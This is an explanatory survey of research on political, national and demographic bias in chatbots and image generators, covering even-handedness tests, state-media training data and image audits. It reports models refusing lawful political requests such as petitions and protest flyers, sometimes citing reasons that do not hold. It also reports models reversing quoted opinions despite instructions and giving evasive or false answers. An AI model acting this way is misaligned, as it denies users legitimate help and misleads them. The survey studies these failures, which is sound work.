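OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare.

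Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests can score the same behaviour differently. In many of Anthropic's prompt pairs, the user openly asks for one side's case, and the model should argue it well. In OpenAI's test, the user asks a loaded question, and the model should answer without adopting its slant. A model that matched the anger of every user, left or right, could therefore do well on Anthropic's even-handedness score and badly on OpenAI's escalation axis.

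### Ratings by Republicans and Democrats

Both companies decided in advance what counted as bias. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University instead had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

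On 18 of the 30 questions, people rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived one in the models of seven of the eight companies. A slant that only Republicans noticed could have come from the raters' own politics. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company says it is committed to unbiased output. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

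Raters noticed omissions as well as opinions. A model from Alibaba answered that the US should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence, and raters judged it left-leaning.

This is a version of the acceptability baseline, and its weakness is that people can be wrong. Hall concedes that an accurate answer may strike people as slanted and that an answer they consider neutral may be inaccurate. He also suspects that a matter-of-fact tone could come across as bias. The ratings are good evidence of what Americans perceive, but weaker evidence of actual bias on topics where the two parties dispute the facts.

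### Why OpenAI's models got opposite results

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* used questions from the same project to test six newer models. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) told each model to answer in no more than 30 words, then classified each answer by hand as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the remaining 93%. It was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles". With about 30 questions, each answer accounts for roughly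 three percentage points, so Claude and Grok were about one answer apart.

The academic study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), concerned the Swedish election of September 2026. It combined each of 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular Swedish election quizzes, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, policy briefs and social media captions. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models received every request, 148,302 in total. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text as wholly or mostly for the proposal, balanced, wholly or mostly against it, or a refusal.

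When the request was neutral, OpenAI's model wrote balanced text more than half the time on 77 of the 107 proposals. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 43, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31, Mistral Large on 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 11 and Grok 4.3 on 9. OpenAI's model, the most one-sided of the six in the *Post*'s test, was the most balanced of the six in this one. The two tests differed in nearly every respect:

| | Schaul | Bruinsma and colleagues |
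|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest, May 2026 version |
| Request | A direct political question | A writing task about a proposal |
| Maximum length | 30 words | 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Country and language | United States, English | Sweden, Swedish |
| Rater | A reporter | An AI judge |
| What the rater looked for | Left-leaning and right-leaning arguments | Support for or opposition to the proposal |

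Length is probably an important part of the explanation. Thirty words is about two sentences, so a model that would normally give each side a paragraph has to leave something out. When a critic put the *Post*'s questions to GPT-5.5 without any of the newspaper's instructions, the share of left-only answers fell by more than half, although many of the two-sided answers still favoured the left. But the word limit can't fully explain why GPT-5.5 usually gave the left's side, because Gemini nearly always fitted both sides into the same 30 words.

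The type of request also matters, since asking whether the US should keep the death penalty invites a verdict, while asking for a policy brief invites a discussion. The *Post* also told the models to write for a 9th-grade reader and avoid the first person, instructions few users would give.

The two studies also define balance differently. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded whether each text supported a proposal. Some proposals were right-wing, such as lower taxes, and others left-wing, such as a new wealth tax, so a text that supports a proposal isn't necessarily left-wing. To find a political direction, the team compared each model's average position with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were nominally closest to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

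This method places cautious models in the middle almost automatically. Parties could score −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal, while balanced text scored 0. A model that wrote only balanced text would be between one and two points from every party, and its nearest party would be the one that most often answered "agree" or "disagree" instead of "completely agree" or "completely disagree". OpenAI's model fits this description fairly well, with distances from the eight parties of only 1.52 to 1.78. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), is right that the models didn't favour any one party, but some of that middle position comes from hedging rather than centrist opinions.

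Country affects the result too. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an American study with a similar set-up found all models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They attribute the difference to Sweden being generally further left on matters such as tax and welfare. For example, GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare counted as left-leaning in the *Post*'s test, but public funding of healthcare is much less divisive in Sweden. The tests differed in too many ways to say how much of the gap each difference explains.

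In the Swedish study, a typical "neutral" request asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already suggests one side. This may be why no model opposed any proposal in most of its texts, and why most of Grok's texts were wholly supportive on 50 of the proposals. The wording also makes the balance of OpenAI's model more impressive, because it often added the other side without being asked.

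Grok was more conservative than the other five models on two gender proposals. On a scale from −2 to +2, it scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.83. On repealing the Gender Recognition Act, it scored +1.92, against an average of +0.79. A habit of supporting whatever the request mentions can't explain these scores, because the two proposals point in opposite political directions. Grok was also more supportive of deporting foreign nationals for minor offences and of prison sentences for children. The Decoder reports a similar result on trans rights from the *Post*'s test, in which Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position.

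### Objections to the Post's test

The Decoder argues that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. One question was whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. By the *Post*'s standard, a model that simply rejects conquest looks one-sided, although many conservatives would reject it too.

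OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more space to add context. Schaul had asked every question five times and found the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments fairly stable. An OpenAI model's classifications of the answers matched the reporter's 98% of the time. These checks make it unlikely that chance or careless sorting explains the results, but they don't address Anthropic's objection, because every run had the same word limit.

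The *Post*'s result is best read as evidence of how these models answer when they have to be brief. That is still useful, because people do ask for short answers, but it doesn't support the claim that 80% of ChatGPT's ordinary political answers omit the conservative case.

A Bloomberg report, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), describes a test in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Because that figure combines three different faults, it doesn't estimate slant. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, and those errors may have had nothing to do with politics.

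### When nobody asks for a side

In most paired prompts, the user has already picked a side, so a model can get a perfect score for even-handedness and still have a clear slant when the user hasn't. For example, it could write excellent letters for and against the asylum centre but say "yes" every time someone asked whether the council should open it.

Real results show a similar pattern. Claude and Grok scored 94% to 96% for even-handedness in November 2025, yet newer versions of both gave only left-leaning arguments in answer to at least 40% of the *Post*'s questions. The comparison is loose because the versions and conditions differed, but the scores don't contradict each other, since they measure different things. Training a model to serve both sides equally also needn't change what it says when nobody has named a side.

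Reporters are supposed to represent other people's views without taking a side, so news writing is a good test of political bias. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, had seven models write news articles from collections of public opinions on 31 topics. They found a persistent left lean across 10,850 articles, and neutral articles were rare even when the supplied opinions were evenly balanced. Larger models were no more neutral than smaller ones.

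The models also amplified minority views on the side they favoured, but went along with the majority when the other side was in the minority. In the asylum story, a model that favoured the centre would give extra space to a few supporters in a hostile town, but not to a few opponents in a welcoming one.

The most troubling result is that in 33% to 38% of quotations, the models changed a supporter's statement to express the opposite view, although the instructions explicitly forbade distortion. The resident who fears longer waits at the doctor's surgery might appear in the article as someone who welcomes the new arrivals. This is fabrication whichever side benefits, and a rater who only checked whether the article quoted both sides could easily miss it.

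### Longer interactions

Nearly all of these tests rate a single answer to a short request, but real conversations can be much longer. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 four-stage role-plays. In a typical scenario, a city declares itself a sanctuary for immigrants. The model has to describe its thoughts and feelings, then weigh conflicting loyalties, name its non-negotiable demands before a deadline, and finally explain what it sacrificed.

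Three AI judges scored the replies from −100 for completely right-leaning to +100 for completely left-leaning. Seven of the eight models averaged between +25 and +39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average wasn't significantly different from zero.

The judges also rated commitment, from 0 for no stance to 5 for a strong stance with a promise of action. Commitment averaged 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 for the role-plays, with a peak of 4.75 at the deadline stage. Political direction hardly changed, moving an average of 0.6 points to the left on the 200-point scale between the first stage and the last.

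The test itself causes part of the rise in commitment, since a model that must name its non-negotiable demands can hardly remain neutral. The stability of the direction is more informative, because it suggests that pressure made the models express an existing tendency more strongly. A test with a single mild question may therefore show the right direction but underestimate how firmly a model will argue once a user insists.

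### How reliable AI judges are

Khetan and Khetan also gave their judges three control texts. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, the clearly left-leaning text averaged +50.1, the clearly right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. The judges could easily tell the texts apart, but they rated the balanced one well to the left of neutral.

If +15.5 were the true midpoint, Llama, the most left-leaning model at 38.6, would be 23 points left of centre, and Grok, at −7.8, would be 23 points right of it. One control text isn't enough to justify this correction, but it does show that zero isn't a reliable centre. The scoring may be partly responsible. It rates texts on ten traits, five liberal and five conservative, and appears to count "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal and "moral certainty" as conservative. If so, a balanced text would score further left simply for being careful.

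The three judges in this study agreed closely with each other, but agreement between AI judges doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share blind spots that people don't have. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness verdicts, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass. Two judges that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

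kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

With 92% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is about 0.56. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 between Claude and GPT-5, and 0.76 between two Claude models. The same imbalance would affect a comparison between human graders, so Anthropic considers the 85% agreement between humans a better yardstick than any of these numbers alone.

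Judges can also disagree mainly about one model. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that Claude and GPT-5, acting as judges, differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex or one side's answer had noticeably better arguments. Both judges used the same written criteria, so part of Llama's low score depends on how strictly the judge applied them.

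Company self-tests add a conflict of interest. The company chooses the topics, criteria, judge and settings, and it can train its model towards the quality it plans to measure. Anthropic openly says that it trains its models to be even-handed and also tests them for it. A high score is therefore good evidence that the training achieved its aim, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of bias. Publishing the test materials helps limit the problem. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test with another judge or with topics from another country. OpenAI has published example prompts and a simplified version of its judge's instructions, so outsiders could build a similar test but not an identical one.

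Researchers independent of the companies also need to check the models they use to rate texts. In the Swedish study, a Google model rated every text, including those by Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bruinsma and colleagues set aside 540 of the texts for two people to classify independently, but had not finished that check when they published their results.

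## Comparisons across languages and countries of origin

A high even-handedness score in English is weak evidence of how the same model answers in Chinese or Russian. To compare answers across languages and countries of origin, researchers ask one model the same question in two languages, or ask models from different countries the same question in one language. Some studies keep the model and the language the same and change only the country that the question is about.

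Results are hard to interpret when the language and the model's country of origin both vary. Suppose a Chinese model answering in Chinese praises a leader, while an American model answering in English criticises the same leader. The difference could come from the language, the developer, or both. Separating their effects requires testing each model in both languages, which gives four sets of answers.

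### Descriptions of the same political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 politicians, activists and other politically relevant people, in as many of the six official languages of the United Nations as each model supported. They first asked the model to describe the person, without hinting that they wanted an opinion. In a new conversation, they asked the same model to rate how positively its description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because people do ask chatbots who someone like Edward Snowden is.

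Chinese models answering in Chinese rated a list of mostly Chinese, Russian, Soviet and North Korean leaders more favourably than American models answering in English did. The American models gave more favourable ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. This comparison changes language and country of origin together, so it can't separate their effects. Buyl and colleagues also averaged the ratings by language and by region and found differences in both cases, but these averages don't fully separate the effects either. For example, the three Russian models supported only Russian and English, so Russian text may have made up more of their training data.

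Another weakness of the method is that each model rated its own descriptions, so a high rating could mean that the model wrote a flattering description or that it rated a neutral one too highly. The models also date from 2024.

Buyl and colleagues found ideological differences between companies in the same country as well as between countries. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan leaned in opposite directions between the United States and Europe on one side and China and Russia on the other. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one.

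Other tests don't find the same national pattern. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) told four models to vote as delegates on 5,602 United Nations resolutions from 1946 to 2012. The two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, tended to disagree with China's real votes. The United States ranked 181st out of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini. On the Swiss questionnaire that Barmettler used, both Chinese and Western models leaned left. A developer's nationality seems to matter most on questions about the developer's own government or its rivals, and much less on questions about rents or taxes.

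### One model in two languages

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and in English. Its Chinese answers were more interdependent, treating a person mainly as a member of a family or group, and more holistic, paying more attention to context and relationships. Its English answers were more independent and analytic. According to MIT Sloan, where Lu works, Baidu's ERNIE shifted in the same direction. Because an American and a Chinese model both changed with the language, the training text in each language seems a likelier explanation than either company's intentions.

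*The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes the study's methods and interpretation. Critics have raised similar doubts about value surveys. It is therefore safer to conclude that the language of a request can change the kind of advice a model gives than that the model has a Chinese and an American personality.

The evidence for a language effect is stronger on politics. In one of the six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese leaders, institutions and the political system in both languages. They translated the answers into a single language and showed them in unlabelled pairs to nine research assistants, who judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the assistants chose that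 answer about half the time, as they would by chance, which rules out the possibility that Chinese answers simply sound warmer about everything.

An AI judge found the same tendency in other models, and the tendency was stronger in the larger ones. The judge chose the Chinese version in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Real questions from Chinese-speaking users gave similar results. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the comparison on newer models, which still give more pro-government answers in Chinese.

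Language also affects whether a model answers. Barmettler cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian and 19% when asked in English. Bard was an American product, so a Russian speaker could lose access to information without using a Russian model.

### Refusals and omissions by Chinese models

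In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. The questions came from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from Chinese social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

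Counting refusals misses answers that leave out the main fact or replace it with a false one. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet according to law, but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was 8.3%, within the American range, so inaccuracy was less typical of Chinese models than refusal.

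Most of these models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The place was in China, in a foreign democracy or invented. The table shows how often the models refused the English requests:

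| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi wrote a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels. General caution doesn't explain this difference, because a generally cautious model would refuse the same petition everywhere. The American models were also more reluctant about China, but much less so than Kimi.

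The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused even requests to mobilise people in favour of the government more often (53.7%) than requests that criticised it without organising anyone (41.7%). Political scientists have found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors are more likely to remove posts that could bring people together than posts that only complain.

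When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected more often, for example by giving heavily qualified advice without explicitly refusing. Such responses made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. An audit that counted only explicit refusals would therefore overstate how helpful the models are in Chinese.

Country averages are less reliable than these matched requests. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests with equally harmful non-political ones. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, but with only eight models, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference was −0.9 points.

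Models can refuse to answer for reasons other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found very high refusal rates when two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, answered in Russian. But in some of the responses it counted as refusals, the model said it didn't know the person. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, while the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. Domestic censorship can't explain the Arabic result, but weaker Arabic skills or less Arabic training text might.

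### Criticism of free and repressive governments

Western models can also criticise some governments more readily than others. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) presents a test by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

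The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the free ones. A user could therefore get a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles more easily than one against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Three of the five free places are outside Europe and North America, so the division isn't simply between Western and other leaders.

DeepSeek's V3 model refused 7% of requests about free places and 35% of requests about restrictive ones, but several American models had gaps at least as wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0% and 30%, and Gemini 3 Pro 1% and 30%. GPT-5.2 refused at nearly the same rate for both groups (23% and 24%), and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

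The reasons models gave for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, saying that its rule applied to any political figure in any country, but it made one against Trump all five times. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarchy, even though the request came from Australia.

Models can be reluctant to write criticism of a government without expressing approval of it. When the Board asked for opinions instead, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the free governments. They were also more likely to advise against joining protests in the restrictive countries, often because of the legal and physical risks.

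Concern for the user's safety may also explain some of the refused flyers, because the request mentioned a protest in the country in question. It does not explain the refusals about Taiwan well, because criticising Taiwan's government is legal there. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places. The models may have learned to treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive.

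The Board tested only two kinds of critical request, in English, through developer interfaces. Its results are good evidence that this difference exists in several companies' models, but they can't explain it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) provides limited evidence about the cause. Topics that are sensitive in China were the ones most often refused by DeepSeek, in both Chinese and English, and also by OpenAI's separate moderation filter. This suggests that an American safety system can treat a subject such as the one-child policy as risky without any order from the Chinese government.

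### State media, post-training and law

Three possible explanations are that governments fill the training text with their own material, that companies add restrictions during post-training, and that national law requires those restrictions. All three could be true at once, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

Waight and colleagues have the best evidence on training text. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites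 copy the material.

Finding the text in a collection doesn't prove that it changes a model. The researchers therefore took Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its training, and trained copies of it further on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates
- ordinary web pages without either kind of news

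Every copy then went through the same English post-training and answered 144 questions about China. Nearly 80% of the time, the copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text also moved the answers, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

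This experiment isolates a cause, since the copies differed only in the text they had received. It can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, which is trained on state media as part of a far bigger collection and goes through much more post-training. Commercial models seem to have memorised some of the material. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from Chinese state media, they completed it correctly 3% to 10% of the time.

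The last of the six studies looked beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. For instance, Waight and colleagues point out that competition between news outlets can increase the demand for negative news.

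State media may matter most in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles and puts their share of web training data at up to 17.8% for Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China.

Bladon and Bent's comparison of Qwen before and after post-training, in which the model became strongly pro-China, is still the most direct evidence of post-training's effect. It shows at which stage the change happened, but not which instruction or example produced it. Three of the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested correctly classified criticism of the government as not organising anyone in 95% of cases, yet Chinese models often refused to write such criticism. The refusals therefore evidently don't come from confusing criticism with organising.

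National law plausibly explains the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models, but the evidence is entirely correlational. China's 2023 rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity. Pan and Xu found that the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes it less likely that the Chinese models simply lack ability. They also found that refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English than between Chinese and American models, so training text alone is unlikely to explain the gap. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect, had the fewest refusals of the Chinese models. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu accept that its academic origins might explain its openness.

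They define censorship as restriction that a government mandates, but they measure it by counting refusals and errors, which doesn't establish that a government required them. A company might restrict political answers because of the law, because it expects trouble or because its customers prefer it, and the refusals could look identical. Liu and colleagues can't separate these motives either. Isolating the effect of the law would require something like two versions of one model, built for markets with different rules and otherwise alike.

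### When a difference between languages is a fault

Buyl and colleagues doubt that neutrality is possible, reject the word "bias" for their findings, and suggest that a range of models with different outlooks may be healthy for democracy. Speakers of different languages hold different views on average and may want different things from a chatbot. Advice that gives more weight to family obligations could suit many Chinese users better than the American default. A model that gave the same answers in every language might just be imposing one culture's norms on everyone.

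This argument is strong when applied to values but weak when applied to facts. No community of Chinese speakers believes that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese nuclear scientist. The legality of a petition depends on where the user lives, but the facts about what happened to a dissident are the same in every language.

It also assumes that text in a language represents the people who speak it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual model whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda, argues that Russian web pages on some topics show a single view because the law suppresses the alternatives. The lack of dissent on those pages therefore doesn't show that Russians agree with them. Such text can also affect answers written for people in other places. In the Llama experiment, training on scripted articles from mainland China also made answers more pro-government in the traditional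 characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

People who speak the same language also differ in power and status. Caste, a system of hereditary rank, still affects marriage, work and housing in India, but a test built around American categories such as race and party has no question about caste. The international comparisons don't cover it either. Buyl and colleagues didn't test Hindi, and their categories include broad labels such as "equality" and "minority groups". Waight and colleagues included India, but measured how favourable the answers were to the country and its government.

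A model could do well on both tests and still give worse career advice to Dalits, the groups at the bottom of the caste order, than to Brahmins, at the top. Researchers could check for this by swapping surnames, since many Indian surnames indicate caste. Agreement with the average Hindi speaker would be the wrong baseline, because a model could meet it by repeating the majority's prejudices.

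## Counts and cultural judgments of generated images

An image generator asked for a nurse has to give the nurse a face, an age and a skin tone, while a chatbot can discuss nursing without describing any particular nurse. Researchers can therefore ask for pictures of a person without specifying gender or ethnicity, and count who appears. Counting works less well for pictures of a wedding or a family meal, where only someone who knows the culture may notice the mistakes, so researchers ask people from the country shown to judge them.

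### Counting who appears

To do a count, researchers write a request that leaves gender and ethnicity open, generate many images from it, label the apparent gender or skin tone of each person, and compare each group's share with a baseline. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) did this for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available in late January 2026. The audit used four requests that most people would treat as synonyms, each followed by the word "photorealistic", and generated 400 images per request from each model, or 3,200 in all. A face-analysis program then labelled the people.

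| Request | Men in OpenAI's images | Men in Google's images |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, the program classified 70.6% of the people in OpenAI's images as male, compared with 6.3% in Google's. Merging the two sets gives 61.5% women, closer to an even split than either model alone, so a pooled figure would hide two strong and opposite defaults. OpenAI's result also depended heavily on the wording. The prompt "a human being" produced hardly any women, while "someone" produced more women than men, so testing only one of them would have been misleading.

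Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male default in its training data, which would resemble the company's trouble with diversity prompts in 2024. The audit covered only finished images, so it can't test this explanation.

The two models produced similar results on race. The program labelled 96.4% of all the people white, far above the white share of the American or world population. It labelled only 44 of the people in OpenAI's images Black or Asian, and none of the 1,600 in Google's.

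Race labels are the weakest part of this method, because a program has to guess the social category of a person who doesn't exist. Balestri therefore also measured skin tone. After correcting for lighting, the audit took the main colours of each face, excluding the eyes and lips, and matched them to standard scales. The Fitzpatrick scale, for example, has six types from pale to very dark. For the prompt "a person", 71% of the people in Google's images were type III or darker, compared with 6% in OpenAI's, so the program's "white" label covered a wide range of skin tones.

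Make-up may explain some of that range. Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush or warm-toned cosmetics, which darken the measured colour, and Google's model showed mostly women. The measurements still support the narrower claim that very dark skin was almost absent, and this claim doesn't depend on race labels. The two darkest types made up at most 6.3% of the images for any request to either model.

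### Amplification as a subtraction

"A person" has no obvious baseline, but occupations do, because governments publish workforce statistics. Researchers can then measure amplification, the amount by which a model exaggerates an existing imbalance:

amplification = share in the images − share in the workforce.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* applied this to 75 occupations in three groups of 25. In the stereotypically male group, 93.0% of the images showed men, while men hold 81.1% of those jobs in the United States. The amplification is 93.0 − 81.1 = 11.9 percentage points. The same subtraction works for the other two groups:

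| Occupations | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | +11.9 points |
| No strong stereotype | 68.3% | 49.8% | +18.5 points |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | +5.5 points |

The paper's averages show that the models depicted more men than the workforce has in every group of jobs, and that the excess was largest in jobs with no gender stereotype. In stereotypically female jobs, the excess was small enough to be chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that the models exaggerate stereotypes in both directions, and its text contradicts its averages by saying that the models showed too few men in stereotypically female jobs.

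Averages across all occupations can be just as misleading as averages across models. Runway's Gen-4 showed men in 46.7% of its images, which looks balanced. However, it showed men in 96% of the stereotypically male jobs and 4% of the stereotypically female ones, and by another of the paper's measures it exaggerated stereotypes more than any other model. That measure compares distances from an even split:

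relative amplification = (distance of the images from 50% ÷ distance of the workforce from 50% − 1) × 100.

For the male jobs, Gen-4's images were 46 points from an even split, compared with 31 points for the workforce, so the model exaggerated the imbalance by 48%. It exaggerated the imbalance by about 40% for the female jobs, an average of 44% across the two groups.

Amazon's Nova Canvas performed best in the study, with men in 64% of its images of male-dominated jobs and 37.5% of its images of female-dominated jobs. That is a good result if the target is equal shares of men and women. However, men's share of the images was 17 percentage points below their share of the real workforce in the male-dominated jobs and 20 points above it in the female-dominated jobs.

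Each model made only one image per occupation, so its share for a group is based on at most 25 images and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. These samples are large enough to distinguish Gen-4 from Nova Canvas but too small to rank the models between them. The workforce figures are also less reliable than they appear, because each is the median of answers retrieved by four language models. The author works for the company that makes the scoring tool, although a human rater agreed with the tool on 135 of 140 images.

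### Changing only the family's income

Researchers can avoid the argument over baselines with a swap test, which compares a model with itself. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, asked three commercial models for ID-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, describing each person once as coming from a high-income family and once from a low-income family.

An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, matched the skin tone in each of the 2,515 usable portraits to the Monk scale, which has ten shades from lightest to darkest. With the five lighter shades counted as light, 96.4% of the high-income portraits showed light skin, compared with 69.4% of the low-income ones. The gap was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5 Image Mini (97.9% and 59.7%) and narrowest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (100% of about 420 high-income portraits and 83.7% of the low-income ones).

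These percentages depend on where the line between light and dark falls. The average low-income portrait from OpenAI's model had a shade of 5.1, almost exactly on that line, so a small shift in shade could move many portraits across it. The average shift in shade, which doesn't depend on the line, was about 1.6 shades for OpenAI's model, 1.5 for Google's and 0.8 for xAI's Grok 2. Adding instructions such as "without makeup" and "plain background" narrowed the gap a little, but not by a statistically reliable amount.

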